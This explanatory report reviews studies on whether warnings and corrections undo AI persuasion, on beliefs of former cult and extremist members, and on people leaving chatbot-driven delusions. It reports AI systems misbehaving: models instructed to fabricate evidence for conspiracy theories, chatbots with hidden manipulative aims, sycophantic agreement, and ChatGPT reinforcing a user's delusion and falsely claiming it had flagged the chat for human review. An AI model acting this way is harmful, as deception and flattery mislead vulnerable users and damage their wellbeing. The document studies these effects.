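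## Does telling people that an AI was wrong or biased undo its influence?

Telling people exactly which of an AI's claims were false can undo its influence, at least for the next few minutes, but telling them only that the AI was biased tends to make them trust it less without changing the opinions it gave them. These results come from two separate 2026 studies, which also differed in what the AI tried to change and how people used it, so the wording of the disclosure may not fully explain the different results.

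### A second conversation to correct the first

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Everyone began with a belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a typical conversation took about five minutes. The paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first appeared as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

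The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. The second study, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o, which argued for the theories just as readily.

People who had heard the case for a theory then went through a correction in two stages. First, they read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had received the full transcript and rebutted each false claim.

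The table shows how far average belief had moved from where it started. The last column is for the other participants, who heard only the case against their theory.

| Study | After the case for the theory | After the correction | After only the case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Second | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second. One participant suspected that the government spreads chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the AI argued for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

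Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the persuasion, because belief ended below where it began. But the starting point may be the wrong comparison. The correction consisted of arguments against claims that supported the theory, so it would probably have lowered belief even in people who had never heard the AI's case for the theory. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 6 to 10 points lower than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. Some of the first conversation's influence may have survived, or the correction may just have been less persuasive than the case against the theory. Giving the same correction to people who had first chatted about something neutral would help distinguish these explanations.

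The conditions were also unusually favorable to the correction. Participants already knew of the theory, but they had encountered the AI's arguments only minutes before and had no time to build on them. They had also just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, and some may have lowered their ratings to be consistent, although the paper cites research suggesting that people in online experiments rarely shape their answers to suit the researchers. Participants rated their belief again only after both stages, so the study can't show what the written disclosure would have done alone.

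There appears to be no later follow-up, so it is unclear whether belief stayed down or rose again as people forgot the correction. The AI's case had also increased people's trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories that it never mentioned, but the researchers did not measure either again after the correction.

### Suggestions that appear as people write

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write about contested issues, some with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. Some of the same researchers had previously found that a biased assistant could shift people's views about social media, as Waldron (2023) describes in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*.

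*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two new experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

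People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. That shift is almost an eighth of the scale's range, proportionally about as large as the shift in the conspiracy experiments. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce its influence. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned left or right, depending on the topic. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers,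 according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The researchers divided the participants among several conditions, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also measured only short-term effects, so the result doesn't show how long the shift lasts, with or without a warning. But disclosures like theirs can't be relied on to return people to their earlier opinions. Most participants thought the AI was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Someone who believes that may see no reason to reconsider an opinion after learning of the bias.

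### Naming the claim or naming the bias

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the conspiracy researchers told people which claims were wrong and why, while the autocomplete researchers told them only that the assistant was biased. In eyewitness studies, too, a debriefing works much better if it names the false detail. People who learn only that an assistant was biased have to work out how much it changed their views, which is very hard if they didn't notice the change.

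A general warning also failed in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026). In this study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the AI a little less than those who didn't see the banner and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologize or make amends. The confidence intervals are consistent with a small benefit of up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

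More specific warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence when people see them beforehand. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. With no notice, their opinions moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, which is unsurprising, since nearly everyone already knew. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions before the chat, including the position it would argue for, how it would do so and that it should hide its purpose. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points, and they argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. Because they read the notice in advance, the experiment doesn't show whether reading it afterward would have changed their minds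 back.

Even a specific disclosure may do little if it doesn't refute anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI shopping assistant, and let them exchange the book for a dollar. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. In the groups where the AI had actively promoted sponsored books, roughly a third of people kept their book at first, and that share fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The drop may have been small because learning that an AI promoted a novel doesn't make the novel any worse. Also, 39% of people in the main persuasion group had not chosen a sponsored book, so the disclosure gave them no reason to change their minds, and its effect on the rest was probably larger.

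Discrediting the AI may add little once someone has refuted its claim. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had a friendly chatbot called Drew tell 120 people a common health myth, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself then corrected the claim. Belief fell by about the same amount in all three groups, although people found Drew less trustworthy when the web page or expert chatbot made the correction. Each group had only 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in belief. The results still suggest that people can give up a false claim without losing trust in the AI that made it.

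### Facts, opinions and one's own words

The two main studies also tried to change different kinds of belief. A conspiracy theory depends on claims about what happened, and a correction can show that some of those claims are false. An argument for standardized testing can be one-sided without being false. Someone who reads that tests help talented students from poor families get noticed might still find that a good point after learning the assistant was set up to favor tests. To undo the assistant's influence on that person, a correction would probably have to supply the arguments the assistant left out.

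This can't be the whole explanation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice halved the shift in opinions about policy. Factual beliefs also aren't always easy to correct. When Clayton and colleagues showed people misinformation about vaccines, a standard disclosure left more than half of its effect on vaccine hesitancy in place (see the section on debriefing).

A third possibility is that people hold on to ideas they helped put into words. This would fit the firefighter experiments, in which students who wrote an explanation kept more of their belief in a discredited theory, and would also explain why the autocomplete suggestions influenced people more than a list of the same AI's arguments. Williams-Ceci told Dolan this might happen in several ways. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, or writing may make one side's arguments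 easier to recall.

However, roughly 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none, and their attitudes shifted too. What they read may still have changed their essays, but they were not defending the AI's sentences as their own. The sycophancy warnings also failed, even though participants in that study only chatted with the AI. Co-writing may make an opinion harder to undo, but general warnings can fail even when people haven't co-written anything with the AI.

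The evidence fits the first explanation best, though no experiment has tested the three against each other. To compare them, researchers could have some people write with a biased assistant and others discuss the same issue with a biased chatbot. Half of each group would then get a general notice, and the other half a point-by-point rebuttal.

### Warnings that people can check for themselves

General warnings seem to work better when people can see the AI's mistakes for themselves. In three experiments published in 2026, Vicente and Matute added warnings to their tissue-sample task, in which an AI always mislabels one type of sample and people later classify samples alone. In the first experiment, they warned people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, they warned only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged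 the type of sample that the AI mislabeled.

| Experiment | With the AI, warned | With the AI, not warned | After removal, warned | After removal, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The first row leaves out students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This is the same information, but it seemed to help less, with error rates of 20% and 13%.

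Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias, but their third experiment supports this less strongly than they suggest. After the AI was gone, people who had used it without a warning made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while those who had received a warning did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. In the first experiment, too, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. Still, in all three experiments, the error rate after removal was 9 to 14 percentage points lower among warned people than unwarned people, so the warning probably helps.

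In the third experiment, the warning hardly affected how often people followed the bad advice, but it seemed to reduce the advice's influence after the AI was removed. Both groups had made more errors than people who never used the AI. After removal, about 32% of those extra errors remained in the warned group and 58% in the unwarned group. Warnings did not clearly change how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer.

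A general warning may have worked here but failed with autocomplete because participants here knew the rule and could compare the AI's label with the cells in front of them. People writing about the death penalty with autocomplete had no such simple way to check a suggestion.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning needs to appear alongside the biased suggestions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by having 488 people chat with an AI to get advice. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, an interface called DISARM marked each manipulative reply for them. They could open a marked reply to see the manipulative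 passage, the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim behind it.

On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points toward the belief the AI was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. This reduction is one of the largest effects of any disclosure in these studies, and unlike a corrective conversation, DISARM did not require anyone to show that the AI's claims were false. People using DISARM still went along with the AI in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged its arguments about six times as often as its motives.

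People rated their belief only before and after the whole conversation, so DISARM may have either reversed a shift caused by the first three replies or prevented a later one. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim, but people who had not used DISARM still rated the advice more favorably than those who had. Learning about manipulation afterward may therefore do less than seeing it pointed out at the time, though people may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier ratings. The researchers did not measure the belief itself again, either after this disclosure or at a later date.

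DISARM also took the tactics and aims from the AI's own plan for each reply, which would rarely be available outside a laboratory. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A tool that flagged the wrong replies might protect people less, or lead them to distrust good advice.

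### Making the AI tell the truth

A company that controls an AI can also try to prevent it from misleading people. In their third study, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, about a third of the increase in the first study. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11 points, so the instruction hardly affected how well it could debunk the theories.

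The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the unconstrained model's. By a rough calculation, each change accounts for about half of the reduction from the second study.

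The fourth study, with 1,272 people, used four of the most advanced models at the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points, although it had the same instructions to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. It still tried to promote the theory in about a fifth of conversations, though Costello and colleagues describe it as refusing almost entirely.

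Truthful statements can also mislead. In the third study, belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory. An AI can mention a suspicious fact and leave out the ordinary explanation for it. Correcting this would require supplying the missing explanation, since there would be few false claims to rebut.

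## What happens to the beliefs of people who leave high-control groups?

People who leave high-control groups differ widely in what they still believe. Most Western prisoners held in China in the early 1950s came out with few of the beliefs their captors had pressed on them. In a 1983 study, most former members of the Unification Church were still attached to its teachings years after leaving. Many former white supremacists say they have rejected the movement's ideas but still catch themselves reacting as if they believed them.

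The former members in these studies had spent months or years in their groups, far longer than anyone spends in an AI persuasion experiment. But researchers generally met them only after they had left, so the studies can't measure how much of their belief lasted. Many of these groups are popularly called "cults", a contested term, and scholars often write "new religious movement" instead.

### Prisoners after their release

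After 1949, China's communist government tried to change some prisoners' beliefs through a program called thought reform. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, describes 40 people who had been through it. The psychologist Edgar Schein based *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) on 15 American civilians who had returned from Chinese prisons. Schein explains that the captors put each prisoner with a small group of others who were further along in their own reform, and that these prisoners did much of the persuading.

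The prisoners had to confess to survive. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, report that the overwhelming majority of Lifton's Western subjects complied under threat without changing their convictions. The main exceptions were a missionary's daughter whom Lifton calls Miss Darrow and a Jesuit priest he calls Father Simon, and even they changed only in part. Lifton thought both were prone to guilt and to all-or-nothing commitments. Father Simon had thrown himself into Catholicism, American know-how and Chinese life before he embraced communism. However, Lifton already knew that both had converted when he looked for these traits, and it is easy to find such traits in someone's past once you know they converted.

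Results were similar among American prisoners of war in Korea. Schein judged their indoctrination a relative failure, given how much effort the Chinese had put into it. Hinkle and Wolff concluded in a 1956 review that the prisoners who truly adopted their captors' ideas had already been somewhat sympathetic to them.

Most of the prisoners in these studies probably never held the beliefs imposed on them, so the studies are weak evidence that such beliefs disappear once the jailers are gone. A man who recites a confession to stay alive and drops it at the border has changed only what he says, much like a participant in an experiment who agrees with a chatbot out of politeness. Release also did more than end the jailers' influence. The prisoners went home to countries and churches that were hostile to communism, which gave them reasons to abandon or hide any sympathy for it.

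### Recruits who leave early

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers often studied the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended its residential workshops near London. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. Another sociologist, James Beckford, estimated that about three quarters of British recruits left within a year.

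Other groups lost members at a similar pace. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* reports that more than 57,000 young people joined the Children of God, later renamed The Family, over 25 years, but that only about 3,000 adults were members at the end. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 members in the United States and later shrank to 2,000 or 3,000.

Such figures show that these groups failed to keep most of the people they reached, but they show less about what those people believed. Someone who leaves after three weeks may never have believed much, and someone who leaves because the work is exhausting may still think that Moon is the messiah. The few who stay for years are also a better comparison for someone who has spent months building a private theory with a chatbot.

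Those few may find it harder to stay away. According to a summary of *Cults and New Religious Movements*, people who leave for good have usually been members for a short time, while long-standing members who leave usually return because they struggle to adjust without the group's support. The summary gives no figures, and its claim fits poorly with the many long-term members whom researchers have interviewed years after they left.

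### Former members years later

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 66 people who had left the Unification Church. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), he reports that 23 of them, or 36%, had serious emotional problems after leaving. About a quarter had sought professional help, and 3% had been hospitalized. An average of 3.8 years after leaving, the former members seemed to have settled into stable lives.

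Most of them also kept what Galanter calls a "notable fidelity" to the group and its beliefs, though 61% thought Moon had harmed members. These findings are compatible, since a person can think badly of a leader and still accept much of what he taught.

Critics of such groups read the same study as evidence of lasting harm. *Cult-Induced Psychopathology* points out that 71% of the sample had clearly left voluntarily, so deprogramming can't account for all of their problems, and that a questionnaire may miss distress that people don't recognize as serious. Both points are fair, but the paper also says that the problems continued for an average of 3.8 years. In Galanter's abstract, that is how much time had passed when the former members appeared stable, so their problems could have ended long before.

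Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God, and compared them with 45 current members. When asked how they felt about having belonged, 67% of the former members chose "wiser for the experience", and fewer than one in ten said they felt duped or brainwashed. A critical *Book Review* (1991) of Wright's *Leaving Cults* argues that the interviews contain many descriptions of manipulation and intense persuasion, even if the former members don't call it brainwashing.

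"Wiser for the experience" is also little evidence of what someone believes. A woman who has decided that the whole doctrine was nonsense could give that answer, and so could one who still prays as the group taught her but is tired of selling flowers. Wright's question measured how people judged a period of their lives. Galanter came closer to asking what former members still believed, and found that most still believed a good deal.

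### How people left, and whom they met afterward

Some members did not leave by choice. In the 1970s and 1980s, worried families hired deprogrammers, who tried to talk members out of their beliefs, often after seizing them by force. In the terms used for AI, deprogramming combined removal with an attempt to discredit the group and refute its teachings.

In Galanter's study, deprogrammed former members had more negative views of the Unification Church than other former members, and had themselves coerced others into leaving. Richardson cites Solomon's 1981 study of former Unification Church members, which concluded that deprogrammed people often adopt the deprogrammers' view that the group had brainwashed them. In *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience*, Lewis (1986) examined both how people left and whom they associated with afterward. In his later summary, *Post-Involvement Attitudes* (2014),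 he reports a high correlation between negative, stereotyped attitudes toward the group and contact with its organized opponents.

In 1987, Lewis and Bromley extended the argument to symptoms. Clinicians had described a "cult withdrawal syndrome" and blamed it on life in the group. Lewis and Bromley asked whether symptoms such as nightmares might instead come from being abducted and held by strangers who attacked the person's religion.

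None of these researchers could randomly assign people to deprogramming. Families were probably more likely to pay for it when a son or daughter was deeply committed or visibly unwell, and a former member who was already angry had more reason to seek out the group's opponents. Either would produce a correlation even if deprogramming didn't change anyone's opinion. Former members could also easily have picked up the idea of brainwashing elsewhere. In one survey of 383 people in Nevada, 78% said they believed in it.

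An explanation learned from someone else can still be true, as when a patient learns from a doctor that she has anemia. The explanation "they brainwashed me" may even help people let go of a belief, as news of arson does in the warehouse fire experiments, because it accounts for years of sincere conviction without requiring any of the beliefs to be true. It could help whether or not the group had used any unusual technique. If so, a former member's account of why they believed is weak evidence about the cause, even when the account has helped them recover.

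### The dispute over brainwashing

Proponents of the view that groups brainwash recruits argue that isolation, guilt and affection can replace physical force. The psychologist Margaret Singer, a leading proponent, wrote that the resulting bond could be stronger than any formed at gunpoint. Clinicians saw former members who had trouble thinking clearly or sleeping. In a survey of former members of several groups, 48% reported nightmares and 42% said they could not break the rhythms of chanting or meditation.

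Most sociologists who studied the groups rejected the idea that they had a technique powerful enough to override anyone's will. Richardson argues that such a technique should have produced much larger groups that lost far fewer people. Anthony and Robbins add that recruits were not a random sample of the public. Robert Wuthnow's survey of the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s scored people on whether they had heard of new religions, held liberal social views, and were free of commitments such as marriage and a settled career. Among those who scored high on all three, seven in eight were attracted to Eastern religious groups and half had taken part in one. As few as 5% of people with very low scores were attracted to these groups.

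These facts refute the claim that nobody can resist, but a demanding and isolating group may still greatly change some of the people who are drawn to it. Lifton held something close to this view. He thought that thought reform worked through an interaction between the setting and the person, and Richardson himself contrasts this "soft determinism" with the stronger claims that later writers made in Lifton's name.

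A belief that lasts after someone leaves a group may have been implanted by the group, or the person may have joined for reasons of their own and kept those reasons after leaving. Galanter's former members, who remained loyal to much of the teaching, seem to fit the second explanation. An implanted belief might be expected to fade once the person gets away, but the firefighter experiments showed that people soon invent their own reasons for an idea that someone else has planted, and those reasons could sustain the belief.

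The two sides also relied on different kinds of former members. Singer acknowledged that most of her therapy clients had been through a deprogramming. Wright found his interviewees partly through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the northeastern United States, and chose only people who had left voluntarily. Such different samples can produce very different results even when both researchers report honestly. Suppose 1,000 people leave a group. Deprogrammers got 100 of them out, and 80 of those feel brainwashed. The other 900 left voluntarily, and 90 of them feel brainwashed. Overall, 17% of the former members feel brainwashed. A researcher who recruits through a network of deprogrammers and meets 80 deprogrammed people and 20 others would expect to find about 66%, while one who interviews only people who left voluntarily would find 10%.

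Some sociologists treated hostile former members as unreliable witnesses in general. Their critics checked this against two court cases between former and current members, and found that most of the former members' information was credible while current members often lied. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule. Even a former member who accurately describes what happened inside a group can be mistaken about why they believed its teachings.

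### What remains after people change their minds

Residue of earlier belief also appears among people who leave ordinary religions. DeWall, Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong who were religious, had once been religious or had never been religious. On average, those who no longer called themselves religious fell between the other two groups in many of their attitudes, feelings and behaviors.

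A religious upbringing may well leave such traces, but the comparison can't prove it, because people who were once religious also tend to have religious parents and friends. They may also have always differed in temperament from people who were never religious. In addition, these studies cover mainstream religion, which mostly lacks the control that defines a high-control group.

*Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of what remains after people leave an extreme commitment. It draws on interviews with 89 former members of American white supremacist groups, 68 men and 21 women, who had belonged for between 3 and 21 years. Most interviews lasted at least four hours. All 89 said they had moved on from white supremacy, some more than a decade earlier.

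Leaving had been substantially difficult for 74 of the interviewees. In 62 of the interviews, people described urges to return to hating or some kind of relapse, and 35 people described hate as an addiction. One man, called Teddy in the study, still got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in a war film. Brent, who had married an African American woman, couldn't stop listening to neo-Nazi rock, though he rejected the lyrics. Carter, who had lived on a paramilitary compound, said that learning to hate took him less than two years and unlearning it took nine. For years he avoided the Bible because he could read it only the way the group had taught him.

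Simi and colleagues distinguish passing thoughts and feelings of this kind from short relapses in which people act as they used to. Bonnie, who had left recently, argued with a restaurant worker over a missing order, shouted a racial insult and gave a Nazi salute on her way out, and was deeply ashamed afterward. Jackson had left more than 15 years earlier and had become a civil rights activist. When he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino man, he raged at her about bloodlines. It took him about half an hour to realize what he had done.

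Jackson would be hard to describe with a single rating. If a researcher had asked him on an ordinary day whether races should stay apart, he would surely have said no and meant it. Under stress, the old view came back for half an hour before he returned to his considered opinion. Others prepare for such moments. Darren, a truck driver, reminds himself that he is "not that guy anymore" when another driver cuts him off and he starts guessing at the man's nationality.

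The study's numbers are hard to interpret because it has no comparison group. Plenty of people who never joined a racist movement have racist thoughts when they are angry, and some of what the former members reported might have happened even if they had never joined. Simi and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, organizations and former extremists with a public presence, so people with a dramatic story of recovery may be overrepresented. The researchers also acknowledge that "addiction" is a familiar way to explain bad behavior and that it relieves the speaker of some responsibility. The reports of goose bumps and a half-hour relapse are still informative, even if "addiction" is the wrong word for them.

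Researchers on extremism distinguish disengagement, which means leaving a group and ending extremist activity, from deradicalization, which means giving up its ideas. One can happen without the other. According to Pacific Standard's *What We Can Learn From People Who Have Left White Supremacy Groups*, many of the people Simi has interviewed left because they disliked their particular organization, and remained racists. Burnout, disloyal comrades, a prison sentence or a new baby can all lead someone to quit, but none of these is evidence against the ideology. A count of people who have left, like a count of people who have deleted a chatbot app, would include many who haven't changed their minds.

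### When a prophecy fails

The most famous study of a belief surviving refutation may describe a belief that didn't last long. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had told her a great flood would come on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers just before it. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretenses, along with several paid observers. No saucers came. Early on December 21, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then telephoned the newspapers it had been avoiding.

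*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that committed believers who had each other's support kept their faith and tried harder to win converts. The book became a founding text for the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce the conflict. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy can reduce the conflict by admitting he was wrong or by finding a reason the prophecy was right after all.

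Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. Martin's circle had been seeking converts for months before December. They had published the prophecy in a magazine, planned a book and pressed their message on visiting teenagers. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment, and the group soon broke up.

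The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he disparaged Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, followed him outside and gave an emotional speech about keeping the faith. Martin wrote the message about the canceled flood only after Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer faked messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

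Kelly has strong evidence about the recruiting and the researchers' conduct, but weaker evidence about what Martin and the Laugheads privately believed. Kelly accepts that the group held to its explanation for several days, and the 1956 book describes a follower who was still writing to Martin for messages in January. The evidence that Martin recanted comes largely from a 1955 interview in which she said she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks could be retreats from the prophecy, but they could equally be new interpretations of it, which Festinger and his colleagues predicted believers would produce. Kelly also notes that none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prophecy. This shows that she stopped promoting it, but she could as easily have done so out of embarrassment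 as disbelief.

Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens who send psychic messages. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to such ideas deepened after 1954, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Kelly had already argued that, by the original authors' own standard, only the specific prophecy counts. The timing supports Kelly, because the Laugheads held occult beliefs and were giving talks about flying saucers before they became involved with Martin. When her prophecy failed, they seem to have returned to roughly what they had believed before, so their later faith in aliens isn't good evidence that beliefs from her group persisted.

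Defenders of dissonance theory say it doesn't depend on this case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* summarizes a reply by the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, who cites many later experiments and points out that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or last forever. This defense is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the 1954 case as evidence that refuted beliefs last.

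Influential reviews of other failed prophecies, by Melton in 1985 and Dawson in 1999, concluded that many religious groups survive them, but Kelly rechecked their examples and found that several of these groups had collapsed. Two of Melton's five groups fell apart at once and a third lost many members. Surviving groups are also far easier to find than dissolved ones, which makes survival look more common than it is. In 1983, Balch and colleagues described a Baha'i group that became smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic after its prediction of an apocalypse failed. A group can survive while most of its members stop believing, or dissolve while a few believe for life, so even a perfect count of surviving groups would not measure how long beliefs last.

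### How far the comparison with AI goes

Long conversations with a chatbot can resemble life in a high-control group in two main ways. The first is isolation. Simi and colleagues argue that white supremacist groups gain influence as members' ties to outsiders weaken, because fewer people are left to disagree. Someone who spends most of his waking hours with ChatGPT, as Allan Brooks did at his worst, has little time for anyone else, and the people he does see may find his new subject hard to follow.

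The other similarity is constant affirmation. Unification Church recruiters praised newcomers, and Martin's followers treated each new arrival as a sign that the aliens were at work. A chatbot can encourage a user at any hour, for as long as the user wants to discuss the topic. However, groups affirm members who accept the group's ideas, whereas a chatbot tends to affirm whatever ideas the user brings. A member who voices doubts meets resistance from everyone around him, and prophets' inner circles are not known for conceding. A chatbot may also reassure a doubting user, but it may instead concede that the doubts are right, as ChatGPT eventually did with Brooks.

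The largest difference is that most chatbot users have no community to leave. CREST's *How Beliefs May Come and Go* describes how members have more to lose by leaving a group as they invest and sacrifice more. Former white supremacists had to replace their friends, music and even clothes. Some churches taught that anyone who left would lose their salvation. A chatbot user may have spent money or embarrassed himself in front of colleagues, and may grieve for the chatbot, but he usually doesn't lose all his friends by changing his mind. That should make a belief formed with a chatbot easier to abandon than a group's doctrine.

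A user who leaves a chatbot also has nobody enforcing his belief. Thought reform relied on fellow prisoners who watched, criticized and reported back, but no other believers will check on the user if he stops mentioning his theory. Nobody else holds the same theory, so he is unlikely to encounter it again in conversation or in the news. If beliefs fade faster when people stop hearing them, a private theory should fade faster than a widely shared ideology. However, he has few people around him who have been through the same thing, apart from the new support groups for former chatbot users.

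Returning to a chatbot is much easier than returning to a high-control group. A former Unification Church member who wants to go back has to find the group, explain his absence and probably move house. A former chatbot user can resume in seconds, often in the same conversation. Melanie, a former member of the American Nazi Party, told Simi and colleagues that a week of white power music would be enough to restore her old way of thinking. She can avoid that music more easily than someone can avoid a chatbot that also writes their work emails.

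## How do people come out of delusions built up with a chatbot, and do they relapse?

In most documented cases, people came out of a chatbot delusion because something outside the conversation contradicted it, or because doctors treated them for mania or psychosis. Some later relapsed, but nobody knows how many, because the evidence is limited to individual stories, a handful of clinical cases and the experience of one support group.

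### Why Allan Brooks stopped believing

Milton describes several challenges to Brooks's new mathematics that failed before Gemini's verdict on May 24. On May 13 Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the two of them were stuck in a role-play, and it assured him that the work was real. Later his older brother visited and told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT about this, and it wrote him a long explanation of why he did not have delusions of grandeur.

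He had consulted Gemini before, but with leading questions, and it replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern-day Einstein. On May 24 he instead described a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was that the discovery was wrong. The New York Times, in a passage excerpted by Longreads, explains that Gemini could break the delusion because it received the whole fantastical story in one message, while ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. That is probably part of the answer, but Gemini hadn't helped build the theory the first time either, so the neutral wording of his second question must have mattered too.

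Brooks had a reason to word the question more carefully. He had just written to dozens of researchers about a message from aliens, and none had replied. He could understand why a famous astronomer would ignore him, but not why all the junior researchers would, so he was already looking for the mistake when Gemini answered. He was still using ChatGPT heavily that day, and in Milton's account he had not received medical treatment first. His case is therefore a fairly clean example of a delusion being contradicted without the chatbot being taken away.

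Brooks seems to have lost his trust in ChatGPT more slowly than his belief in the mathematics. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read more than a million words of the transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks was skeptical, but a few hours later he asked it for the status of the report.

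Giving up the belief was also painful for Brooks, who described suicidal thoughts and deep shame in an interview with NPR, republished by Michigan Public. He is now in therapy.

### Promises that failed and programs that did not run

Other people gave up their beliefs when they saw the chatbot's claims fail. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles. ChatGPT told her that she had lived thousands of past lives and would meet her soulmate, a woman named Aven, on a beach at sunset. Nobody came. About a month later, on ChatGPT's recommendation, she went to meet Aven at a bookstore. When nobody came there either, her spiral ended. Small had believed in past lives before these conversations and apparently still does, so she seems to have returned to roughly her earlier views.

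Joe Alary, a man in his fifties from the Toronto area, believed that he and his chatbot were close to a grand unified theory of physics. Over five months he lost 60 pounds and spent more than $25,000 on equipment. His therapist called the police, and Alary spent time on a psychiatric ward, but he was still convinced when he left. He refused to take mood stabilizers after the chatbot supported his doubts about them. Then he sent his work to programmers he had hired. They found that he had been saving over the same file every day and that it held only meaningless pseudo-code. Alary deleted the chatbot's files and wept.

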